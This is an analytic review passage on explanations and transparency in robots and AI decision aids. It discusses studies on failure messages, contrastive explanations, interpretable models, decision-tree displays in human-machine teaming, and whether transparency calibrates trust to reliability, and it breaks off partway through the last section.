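Checkers can run before, throughout or after an action. In the branch for detecting a screw, three actions have six checkers between them. One continuously checks that the robot's head camera data is up to date, another tests a condition before an action starts, and the other four test the results of actions. If an action or a checker fails, the robot retries the branch, up to three times.

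The delivery robot could have a checker like this:

```
Recharge (sequence)
├─ Battery below 30%?
├─ Dock clear?        (assumption checker)
└─ Charge
```

If the robot can detect the pallet from a distance, "Dock clear?" fails before Charge starts, so the robot can report the problem in advance. The checker improves the message, but the robot still sets off on a low battery.

A checker also covers only the problems its designer thought of. If someone unplugged the dock, "Dock clear?" would succeed, Charge would fail, and the robot could report only that Charge had failed. LeMasurier and colleagues inserted their checkers by hand and hoped to use machine learning to identify which assumptions matter for which tasks.

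### Naming the failed action raised trust more than understanding

The cause message did best on every measure in the table.

| Result | Bare | Failed action | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis: bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct diagnosis: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct diagnosis: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Confidence in diagnosis (1–7) | 5.21 | 5.72 | 6.00 |
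| Trust (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–7) | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |

Since each person heard each message once, the three failures can be combined. Of the 186 diagnoses for each message, 73 were correct with the bare message, 83 with the failed action and 135 with the cause. The gain of ten from naming the failed action could be due to chance. LeMasurier and colleagues report significant differences between the bare and failed-action messages for the empty bin and the caddy, but their test compares how often people chose each answer, including each wrong one, rather than how often they were correct.

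Naming the failed action produced about half of the rise in trust (0.42 of 0.81 points) but only about a sixth of the rise in correct diagnoses (10 of 62). It also made people significantly more confident in their diagnoses. An engineer who measured only trust and confidence would therefore have overestimated how much the message helped people diagnose failures.

A true message misled people when the bin was empty. The robot could not pick up a screw because it had not detected one, and it had not detected one because there were none. Yet 52% of those who heard the failed-action message concluded that the robot had failed to detect screws that were in the bin. Only 5% of those who heard the bare message made this mistake, and their most common answer was "Not sure". LeMasurier and colleagues consider the mistake a partial understanding, since these people knew that the problem involved detecting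 screws. But a helper who believed it might clean the camera when the bin needed refilling.

The high scores for the cause message show that people took in the message, but not that they understood how the robot chooses its actions. The robot had already told them more or less what the question asked, and nobody had to predict what it would do next.

The increase in trust may also have had little to do with understanding. Every failure came from something in the robot's surroundings, so naming the cause also showed that the robot was not to blame. The robot failed in all nine videos, and whether it deserved more trust is a separate question.

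In another study, *Influence of Different Explanation Types on Robot-Related Human Factors* (2024), people rated several kinds of explanation for a robot's navigation. Explanations that named the constraint causing the robot's behavior generally scored highly, while apologies scored poorly.

### Did the earlier warning help?

The cause message came earlier than the others because a checker can detect a problem before the robot attempts an action that is bound to fail. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of hearing the cause from the effect of hearing it sooner. Separating them would require some participants to hear the cause only after the robot had failed.

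People did prefer the timing of the cause message, rating its appropriateness 5.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.35 for the failed-action message and 3.76 for the bare message. But the failed-action and bare messages came at the same point, so the significant difference between their ratings must reflect something other than timing. People may have been more annoyed at waiting for an uninformative message. One participant complained that the robot had stood still for "quite a while" before reporting its failure without a reason.

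A later message may sometimes be better. Several participants thought the robot was right to look for a solution before asking for help. A robot that reports every problem immediately would interrupt people with problems it could have solved by trying again.

When asked which message they preferred, 127 people chose the cause, 49 the failed action and 7 the bare message.

### Explanations written by a language model

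Templates produce clumsy sentences, such as "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". One participant preferred none of the three messages and asked for one that was grammatically correct. LeMasurier and colleagues therefore planned to compare their templates with explanations written by a language model.

Love and colleagues describe a system that gives a language model the behaviour tree, its current state and any assumptions that no longer hold. LeMasurier and others then tested the approach in *Templated vs. Generative* (2024). Love and colleagues report that people found the model's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than the templated ones.

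More natural wording is therefore not enough to make an explanation better. But this result, like that of the earlier test of two small models, may not apply to current models.

### Using the question to shorten the answer

Even correct and well-written explanations can contain too much information. A decision may depend on a long chain of goals, conditions and preferences, while the person asking wants to know about only one. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the alternative the person had in mind to decide what to leave out.

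Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs that choose plans based on what they believe and what they want to achieve. A goal-plan tree represents these choices. Its leaves are actions, and each node above them is a goal that the agent achieves by doing all of its children or by choosing one. Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee:

```
Get coffee (choose one)
├─ Get kitchen coffee (in order)    if a staff card is available
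│   ├─ Get staff card (choose one)
│   │   ├─ Get own card             if it has its own card
│   │   └─ Get colleague's card     if a colleague's is available
│   ├─ Go to kitchen
│   └─ Get coffee
├─ Get office coffee (in order)     if Ann is in her office
│   ├─ Go to office
│   ├─ Get pod
│   └─ Get coffee
└─ Get shop coffee (in order)       if it has money
    ├─ Go to shop
    ├─ Pay
    └─ Get coffee
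```

A goal marked "in order" works much like a sequence in a behaviour tree. When a goal is marked "choose one", the agent picks the available option it values most. Unlike in a fallback, the order of the options doesn't matter. Winikoff also allows ordered choices, in which the agent takes the first option whose condition holds.

Suppose that Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its card, the program works upwards from that action and collects three kinds of reasons:

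- desires, which are the goals above the action, leaving out "choose one" goals because the option chosen is more informative
- beliefs, which are the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out other options
- valuings, which are preferences over other options that were available

The full answer has six reasons. If the person asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two remain.

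| Reason | Kind | In the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee. | Desire | No |
| It had its own card. | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available. | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office. | Belief | No |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's. | Valuing | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | Valuing | No |

To shorten the answer, the program finds the lowest goal that the two actions share, here "Get staff card". It leaves out everything above this goal, which would have been the same whichever card the agent fetched and so can't explain the choice between them. The program also leaves out the conditions for earlier actions. Winikoff reasons that people ask about the first action that surprises them, so they already accept the ones before it.

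How much this helps depends on which alternative the person asks about. If the person asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, Winikoff's rules keep all six reasons in the answer, because the two actions share only the goal at the top of the tree. One of those reasons is Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the choice between the kitchen and the shop.

People often don't name an alternative, in which case the program combines the answers for every alternative it treats as possible. In the coffee example, these include the shop, so the answer again has six reasons.

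In larger trees, contrastive answers can be much shorter than full ones. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the two kinds of answer. As the full answers grew past about ten reasons, the typical contrastive answer stopped getting longer.

### When a full explanation did worse than none

Winikoff then tested the explanations in an online survey. It received 161 responses, and the analysis kept 104 and excluded those that failed attention checks or rated trust inconsistently. Participants read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group received full explanations of what the system did, another received contrastive explanations and a third received none, with about 35 people in each group. Software produced the explanations from a goal-plan tree, and Winikoff put them into English by hand.

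| Median trust (1–5) | No explanation | Full | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.50 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

The paper swaps the two medians for full explanations in one passage, but they are the lowest either way. People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and p = 0.042 for the drone). However, trust did not differ significantly between either kind of explanation and no explanation.

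Participants also judged whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six situations, those who read full explanations were less inclined to believe it had than those who read none (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). These differences are statistically significant, whereas the lower trust ratings could be due to chance. Winikoff nevertheless describes full explanations as reducing trust.

Winikoff suspects that explanations lower people's confidence when they are too long or complex. He cites Kaptein and others, who found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, and suggested that the explanations told people things they already knew. A longer explanation may also give people more to disagree with. For example, someone who thinks the drone was right to search an area may change their mind after learning why it did.

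At the end of the survey, all participants compared full and contrastive explanations side by side. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the rest. In one situation where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation covered only why the robot had not tossed the pancake instead, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants preferred the full explanation because they had never expected the robot to toss the pancake.

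The same could happen with the delivery robot. If the customer asked why the robot went to the charger, and the program wrongly assumed she had expected it to fetch another parcel, the program's explanation might be correct but not answer her question. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

The survey gives little evidence about understanding. Participants only rated how well they understood each system, and contrastive explanations raised this rating in one of six situations (p = 0.041). With six tests, a single result like this could easily be due to chance. In an experiment on autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and others, which Winikoff also cites, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but they helped people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

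### Short and detailed descriptions

In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi varied the length and timing of explanations in human-robot interaction (HRI). Participants watched four videos of a robot moving or folding cloth. Short captions named the action, such as "Placing the cloth", while detailed ones added information such as where the robot was placing it. Some participants saw captions throughout, some saw them only when something went wrong or the robot changed its plan, and some saw none.

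The researchers measured transparency with the Human-Robot Interaction Video Sequencing Task (HRIVST), in which participants put clips from a video in chronological order. The first and last clips are worth two points each, and the clips between them share another two. Questions about the robot's intention are worth up to two more, for a maximum of eight, so most of the score depends on whether people can reconstruct what the robot did.

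| Captions | People | Average score (0–8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 6.63 |
| Short, throughout | 10 | 7.19 |
| Detailed, throughout | 14 | 5.75 |
| Short, only when plans changed | 8 | 5.95 |
| Detailed, only when plans changed | 6 | 6.73 |

Nair and colleagues suggest using short captions during normal operation and detailed ones when the robot's plan changes. But none of the differences was statistically significant, and the groups were too small to support firm advice. People who saw no captions already scored 6.63, which left little room for improvement.

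The results for timing were also mixed. Showing captions only when the plan changed went with higher scores for detailed captions and lower scores for short ones. In the video where the cloth came unfolded and the robot handed it to a person, the six people who saw a detailed caption only at that point averaged 7.08, while the 21 who saw no caption averaged 7.00.

The evidence that people like short explanations is better. Nair and colleagues cite a study of 366 people by Han, Phillips and Yanco, in which participants wanted robots to give concise summaries and answer only a few follow-up questions. But what people want may differ from what helps them. Winikoff's participants trusted systems more with contrastive explanations but did not consistently prefer them.

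Longer explanations can also be useful. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, people watched videos of robots that failed to complete an inspection. Under some conditions, explanations that included the robot's history increased trust and confidence and helped people keep an accurate mental model. LeMasurier and colleagues cite similar work by Das and others, in which explanations that included the context of a failure and the robot's earlier actions helped non-experts identify errors and suggest solutions.

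### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between studies probably comes from how much people could work out without an explanation. LeMasurier and colleagues' robot failed for reasons that were often hard to see, so naming the cause gave people new information. Winikoff's systems did sensible things that participants had just read about, and Nair and colleagues' captions described actions that viewers could already see.

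The gearbox experiment supports this explanation. Viewers could see the experimenter move the bin, and 59% diagnosed that failure correctly after the bare message. Naming the cause raised this by only 14 percentage points, compared with 39 points for the empty bin and 48 for the distant caddy, two failures that fewer people diagnosed correctly from the bare message.

This also explains why length alone is a poor guide to an explanation's usefulness. The cause message was about as long as the failed-action message but far more useful. Including a robot's history makes an explanation longer, but it gives a bystander who arrived late information they couldn't otherwise have. Winikoff's full answers and Nair and colleagues' detailed captions were also longer, but much of the extra material was irrelevant to the question or already visible on the screen.

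The experiments also differed in design. LeMasurier and colleagues' participants heard all three messages, so someone who had already heard the robot name a cause may have rated the bare message more harshly. Winikoff's participants rated trust after seeing only one kind of explanation, or none. Their ratings also correlated with how much they trusted technology in general (0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone). With only about 35 people in each group, these differences between people could easily hide a modest benefit from explanations.

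Studies also conflict on whether explanations make a robot seem more intelligent. They did in the gearbox experiment, but Nair and colleagues cite a study by Ambsdorf and others in which explanations made a robot seem livelier and more human-like without significantly changing how intelligent or competent it seemed. A robot that reports an empty bin shows that it has noticed something, which gives people more reason to revise their opinion of what it can do than an explanation of a routine action does.

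## Does showing people the full decision logic help them use it well?

In experiments, seeing a system's full logic, when it is simple enough to show, has helped people predict the system's output. It has seldom helped them with the task itself, and in some cases it made them worse at correcting the system's mistakes. The argument for showing the full logic is that people can decide for themselves what matters in it, and should then know when to follow the system and when to overrule it. A spoken explanation passes on only part of the logic, so a designer or a program has to choose which part.

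### The case for models that are readable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations making serious decisions should use models that people can read rather than add explanations to models they can't. One reason is that surrogate models misstate some of the decisions they imitate. Rudin adds that a surrogate can also reproduce a model's decisions using different factors. For example, ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The linear model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

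Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, this short list of rules had similar error rates:

```
Age 18–20 and male                 → predict arrest within two years
Age 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences   → predict arrest within two years
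More than 3 prior offences         → predict arrest within two years
Otherwise                          → predict no arrest
```

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that the designer will give up for a shorter list. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

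Readable models are also easier to correct. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more computation and expertise to build, but considers them worth the effort to avoid a flawed decision.

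Rudin also argues that people can use a model better when they can see its logic. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. If they could see the logic, they would notice the omission and could allow for it. Rudin did not test this on judges, but a series of experiments has tested a similar idea on people estimating apartment prices.

### Pricing apartments with visible or hidden logic

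*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and the researchers either showed or hid its coefficients. In the two-feature version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot $1,000.

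Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, for nearly every apartment, the same prediction from the model. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, not from the quality of its advice.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. They then worked through twelve more without learning the prices. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

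The last apartment, which was invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both versions of the model predicted a price $700,000 higher than for an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom. Neither accounted for whether a one-bedroom apartment needs three bathrooms, so a participant who noticed the odd layout had good reason to estimate a lower price than the model did.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to find the visible two-feature model the easiest to simulate, and people did (p < 0.001). The researchers also expected people to follow it more closely than the hidden eight-feature model, but found no significant difference (p = 0.5). On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

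The researchers did not predict which group would be better at correcting large errors, because understanding the model might help people spot a mistake or make them more willing to accept the prediction. People who could see the logic stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't (p = 0.003).

The other experiments repeated the comparison with some changes. The last column of the table refers to the same three-bathroom apartment each time.

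| Experiment | People | Main change | Did people follow the visible two-feature model more than the hidden eight-feature one? | Did visible logic make people worse at correcting the large error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | No (p = 0.5) | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to typical US prices | No (p = 0.626) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before meeting the model | No (p = 0.384) | No (p = 0.847) |
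| 4 | 800 | No guessing what the model would predict, and warnings for some people | Not tested | Without a warning, yes (p < 0.001). With one, no (p = 0.996) |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

For example, someone who first guesses $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model either (p = 0.205).

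### Did too much information hide the error?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why visible logic made errors harder to correct. One is information overload, because people busy with the coefficients may overlook something odd about the apartment. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were good at guessing its predictions, so the guess on their screen was probably too high. Those who saw no coefficients seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and guessed lower.

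The third experiment could not separate these reasons. Participants saw their own first estimate on the screen instead of a guess about the model, which removed the anchor. But they also looked at each apartment before seeing any coefficients, which gave them a better chance of noticing the layout.

In the fourth experiment, participants didn't have to guess the model's prediction, but those who could see its logic were still worse at correcting its error. Anchoring on their own guesses therefore can't be the whole explanation. Some participants also saw a red message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They made better estimates, and seeing the logic no longer made a significant difference. The same was true for a second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, although seeing the logic may still have had a smaller effect there (p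 = 0.101).

These results are consistent with overload, but they don't prove it. The researchers did not measure what people looked at, and the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, which has few numbers to take in. Visible logic might instead have made the high price seem justified. Someone who sees that each bathroom is worth $350,000 has a reason to accept the price, and a warning would undermine that reason too. The eight-feature model gives better evidence of overload. When its coefficients were visible, people were worst at simulating it, deviated most from its predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers had not planned that analysis, but the pattern appeared in both of the first two experiments.

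The coefficients did help the researchers, who invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. This supports Rudin's claim that readable models are easier to debug. The researchers were looking for a weakness and had time to find one, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. The same information can therefore help people test a system without helping them use it.

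Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own judgment before showing them the model's, and hiding the logic until they ask for it.

### Working beside a robot with its decision tree on screen

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested showing people the full decision logic of a machine that acts over time. A person and a simulated robot worked together on a house made of 89 parts in the computer game Minecraft. The robot gathered materials, made some tools and parts, and left its surplus in a shared chest, but only the person could build the house.

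Two small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes, controlled the robot. The first classified what the person was doing, and the second used that result to choose the robot's next action. The second tree had a different version for each of the five phases of building the house.

The researchers compared three displays. At different times, people saw no explanation, a short message with the robot's current action, such as "Chop Birch Wood", or the full trees with the active branches highlighted, much as ABOD3 highlights the R5 robot's plan. The robot's own view of the game was always on screen.

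The first study measured situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Each of the 48 participants watched about ten minutes of play with each display. The researchers stopped the game every two minutes to ask multiple-choice questions. The hardest questions were about what the robot would do next, what it would do if the situation were different, and what would have to change for it to do something helpful.

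The second study measured teamwork. Thirty people who had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours first built the house alone, then built it three times with the robot, once with each display. They believed they were working with three different robots.

| Measure | Status message, compared with no explanation | Full tree, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is happening | No significant difference | No significant difference |
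| Understanding how the robot decides | Better | Better, and also better than the status message |
| Anticipating what it will do | No significant difference reported | Better |
| Building time, novices | Faster | No significant benefit |
| Building time, experts | Slower (both displays combined) | Slower (both displays combined) |

The tree was the only display that significantly helped people anticipate the robot, which is good evidence that a small tree can improve behavioural transparency. But it did not make novices or experts faster. Novices did best with the status message and were significantly slower with the tree. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower when they saw both trees than when they saw only the one that chose the robot's actions.

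Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful robot would do, so reading the tree took them more time than it saved. This is plausible, because the researchers had tuned the robot to be cooperative, which left little for an expert to catch or correct. The tree might have been more useful with an unhelpful robot.

The findings on expertise are tentative. Paleja and colleagues divided participants into 17 experts and 13 novices after noticing that their times for building the house alone fell into two clusters. They also measured awareness and teamwork in separate studies, so the results don't show whether the experts who slowed down were the ones who understood the robot best.

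People's ratings favoured the tree more than their building times did. They rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they had the tree than when they had no explanation. Novices and experts gave similar ratings. Those who saw only the tree that chose the robot's actions also trusted the robot more (p < 0.05).

### Seeing the tree or being able to change it

The Minecraft players could read the robot's logic but not change it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, compared the two. Their 50 participants played a cooking game with a computer-controlled partner, for four rounds in each of two kitchens. Each of five groups had ten people:

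- One group saw the partner's decision tree between rounds and could edit it.
- One saw a tree that the partner revised by itself after each round.
- One saw a tree that stayed the same.
- One played with that same unchanging tree but never saw it.
- One played with a neural network.

The third and fourth groups provide the cleanest test of structural transparency because their partners followed identical trees. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve the team's score. The researchers had simplified the trees to two or three outcomes, so size is unlikely to explain the result. However, an outcome could contain several actions with different probabilities, which limits how well anyone could predict the partner. With only ten people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

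Being able to edit the tree helped in the second, more complicated kitchen. The group that could edit it, and so use it for control as well as information, scored higher than the groups with a fixed tree, whether visible or hidden. That group also improved significantly over the four rounds.

People with neural-network partners scored highest in the first kitchen, and in the second they beat every group except the one that could edit its partner's tree. This was partly because the networks were already better players. In simulated games before the experiment, the network averaged 403 points in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees. Rudin's argument that readability need not reduce accuracy did not hold for these trees, but Rudin was mainly discussing predictions from structured data, not partners that learn to cooperate by trial and error.

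Expertise had a different effect in the second kitchen, where participants who were more familiar with decision trees improved more across the rounds. In Minecraft, "expert" meant someone who built quickly. A display can be less necessary for people skilled at the task but more useful for people skilled at reading trees. A warehouse worker or a robotics engineer may have one skill without the other.

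### Trees compared with other explanations

A decision tree might still do more for trust than simpler explanations. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation, using 286 people in eight groups. Participants received advice from a virtual agent as they answered common-sense questions about imaginary people. In the main part of the study, the agent was wrong on 5 of 14 questions. The decision tree was a flow chart with three true-or-false checks.

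| Explanation | Rated explainability (30–210) | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the main factor | 170 | 63.5 |
| Importance of each factor | 167 | 61.8 |
| Share of experts choosing each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

The groups did not differ significantly in trust, accuracy, speed or how often people took the agent's advice. The tree scored significantly higher on explainability than the probabilities, but only the counterfactual explanations scored significantly higher than no explanation.

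Yet across all participants, those who gave higher explainability ratings also reported more trust (a correlation of 0.56). People who feel they understand a system may trust it more, but that doesn't mean that giving them an explanation will raise their trust. For example, a participant who generally likes technology might rate both highly. The same caution applies to the correlation that Atf and Lewis found by pooling studies.

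Silva and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, including convincing ones for the agent's wrong answers. The tree did not control anything, so their results are better evidence of how people respond to a flow chart than of how they respond to seeing a system's real logic.

### Do newer studies change the picture?

More recent work mostly supports the finding that showing people the decision logic has small effects on what they do. It gives less support to the idea that showing the logic is usually harmful.

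Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. Their readable model added up the effects of six factors, such as temperature and time of day, and some participants saw a graph of each effect. Among the 180 who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs used it, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't (p = 0.724). Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes increased use much more, from 51.1% to 73.9% (p = 0.003). This resembles the cooking game, where people gained more from control than from information.

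People who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 108.8 bikes compared with 115.9, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would need 1,289 participants to detect an effect this small reliably. They showed the graphs only once, before people began predicting, so participants may have forgotten or ignored them.

Some readable models are also harder to use than they look. In a survey for *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), people used a model's coefficients to work out how its output would change. They were far worse at judging the size of the change with logistic regression, a standard model for predicting probabilities, than with a simpler linear version. Most said neither was easy to use.

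Even a simple model's advantage can depend on the data. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. Charts showed how much weight each model gave to its most important features. When the data had a value for every feature, people who saw charts of a simple linear model chose correctly 55.1% of the time, compared with 49.5% for people who saw random weights. With sparser data, the figures were 46.7% and 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with meaningless charts simply picked the model with the smaller error on screen, which would have been right for six of the ten sparse examples. The number of features in the charts made no clear difference, so although a two-feature model is easy to simulate, its quality may not be easier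 to judge.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People did better with AI advice and explanations than with no help, but only a little better than with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits. The type of explanation made no significant difference, but Haag compared feature weights, counterfactuals and examples, not trees or rule lists that people could read in full.

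The most hopeful result is that explanations may help more when people also get feedback on the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI, comparing each team with the better of the person or the AI working alone. When people received explanations but never learned the right answers, teams did worse than the better member by about 0.31 standard deviations. When people received both, teams did better by about 0.30, though the uncertainty range included no benefit. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both, and none of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so the pattern justifies running such an experiment but doesn't prove that feedback makes explanations work.

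If feedback does matter, many experiments may underestimate what people could do with visible decision logic after weeks of use. The typical study that Berger and colleagues examined had one session, no practice and about 30 decisions.

### From apartment prices to a moving robot

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that they tested one kind of model on members of the public, and that results might differ with decision trees, rule lists or expert users. A tree has an advantage over a linear model for someone trying to predict a robot, because it usually requires only a few checks rather than arithmetic with every coefficient. When the delivery robot's battery is at 25%, a reader needs only the first branch to know that it will charge, and software can highlight that branch. People in the Minecraft study anticipated the robot better with the tree, which supports this expectation.

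Unlike an apartment, though, a robot keeps moving while someone reads about it, and so do the highlights on its tree. A person who looks at the screen has to look away from the work, which may have slowed the expert builders. This distraction should matter less to an engineer reviewing a recording than to someone sharing a corridor with the robot.

People can also do less with a correct prediction about a robot. In the pricing task, anyone who disagreed with the model could enter a different number, but someone near a robot may only be able to stop it, help it or plan around it. Knowing the robot's next action is useful only if it changes one of those choices. If the customer learns from the tree that the delivery robot is about to turn back and charge, she can collect the parcel herself, but she doesn't need the tree if the robot is coming straight to her.

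People get more feedback from robots than participants got in the pricing task, where they never learned the true prices of the test apartments. Someone who sees a robot shuttling back and forth near its dock can compare this with what they expected from the tree, so people may learn to use the tree over time. But feedback comes too late for rare failures, such as a battery that runs out because its gauge was stuck.

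The error with the three-bathroom apartment probably carries over most directly, because it came from something the model left out. The delivery robot's tree has no check for a pallet in front of the dock. Someone who sees "Battery below 30%?" succeed and "Charge" light up may find the decision sensible and never look at the dock. A message such as "something is blocking the dock" should help more than a clearer drawing of the tree. Assumption checkers like those in the gearbox robot's tree can produce such messages for problems the designer has foreseen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a separate model to recognise unusual cases, which could also alert people to some that nobody had listed.

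## Does greater transparency make trust match reliability?

An explanation that makes people trust a robot more is an improvement only if the robot deserves the extra trust. Most of the trust ratings described so far can't show whether it does, because everyone in the experiment used an equally reliable system. Two measures of behaviour give better evidence. Over-reliance is the share of a system's wrong recommendations that a person follows, and under-reliance is the share of its right recommendations that the person rejects.

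Suppose a robot makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and its designers then add an explanation to each one:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 90% |
| Correct outcomes, if every rejection reverses the outcome | 70 | 78 |

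The correct outcomes are the right recommendations the user accepts plus the wrong ones she rejects, so they rise from 70 (60 + 10) to 78 (76 + 2). But the errors she fails to catch also rise, from 10 to 18. Her acceptance rate goes from 75% to 95% for right recommendations and from 50% to 90% for wrong ones, so she now hardly distinguishes between them.

Which figure matters depends on what each mistake costs. If following a wrong recommendation costs *k* times as much as rejecting a right one, the total cost changes as follows:

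```
Before:  20 + 10k
After:    4 + 18k
```

The explanations reduce the total harm only if *k* is less than 2. The number of correct outcomes is a fair measure when a robot sorts parcels between two vans, because either mistake delays one parcel. But when a robot reports whether a building is safe to enter, an uncaught error can kill someone, while an unnecessary precaution takes a minute.

Even the number of correct outcomes can make an explanation look more helpful than it is. A user who accepted everything without thinking would get 80 right, two more than the user in the example. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore warns against treating agreement with an accurate system as appropriate reliance.

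### The same explanations from a good robot and a faulty one

A strong way to test calibration is to give some people a reliable robot and others an unreliable one, and to vary the explanations in both groups. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, ran such a test online with 140 people. Each person worked with a simulated robot on three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned a building and reported whether it was safe, and the person then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took time to put on, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation and had to restart the mission.

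One robot was always right. The other's camera couldn't detect gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe, and about 17% of its reports were wrong. Some people heard only the robot's verdict, while others also heard what its sensors had picked up or how confident it was.

| | Faulty: verdict only | Faulty: sensor readings | Faulty: confidence | Always right: verdict only | Always right: sensor readings | Always right: confidence |
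|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.07 | 6.15 | 6.39 | 6.57 | 6.18 |
| Compliance | 74.2% | 81.5% | 84.6% | 93.4% | 93.0% | 87.8% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 87.0% | 91.9% | 93.4% | 93.0% | 87.8% |

Compliance is the share of the robot's recommendations that people followed. For the robot that was always right, compliance equals the share of correct decisions, and the explanations had no significant effect on any measure. For the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly raised trust and the share of correct decisions. Compliance also rose, but not significantly.

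By the ratings alone, the explanations made people's trust match the robots' reliability less closely. People trusted the good robot about two points more than the faulty one when they got no explanations, but trusted the two almost equally when they got confidence statements.

People's decisions give a better impression. Wang and colleagues don't report over-reliance, but it follows from the figures they do report, because each decision had only two options:

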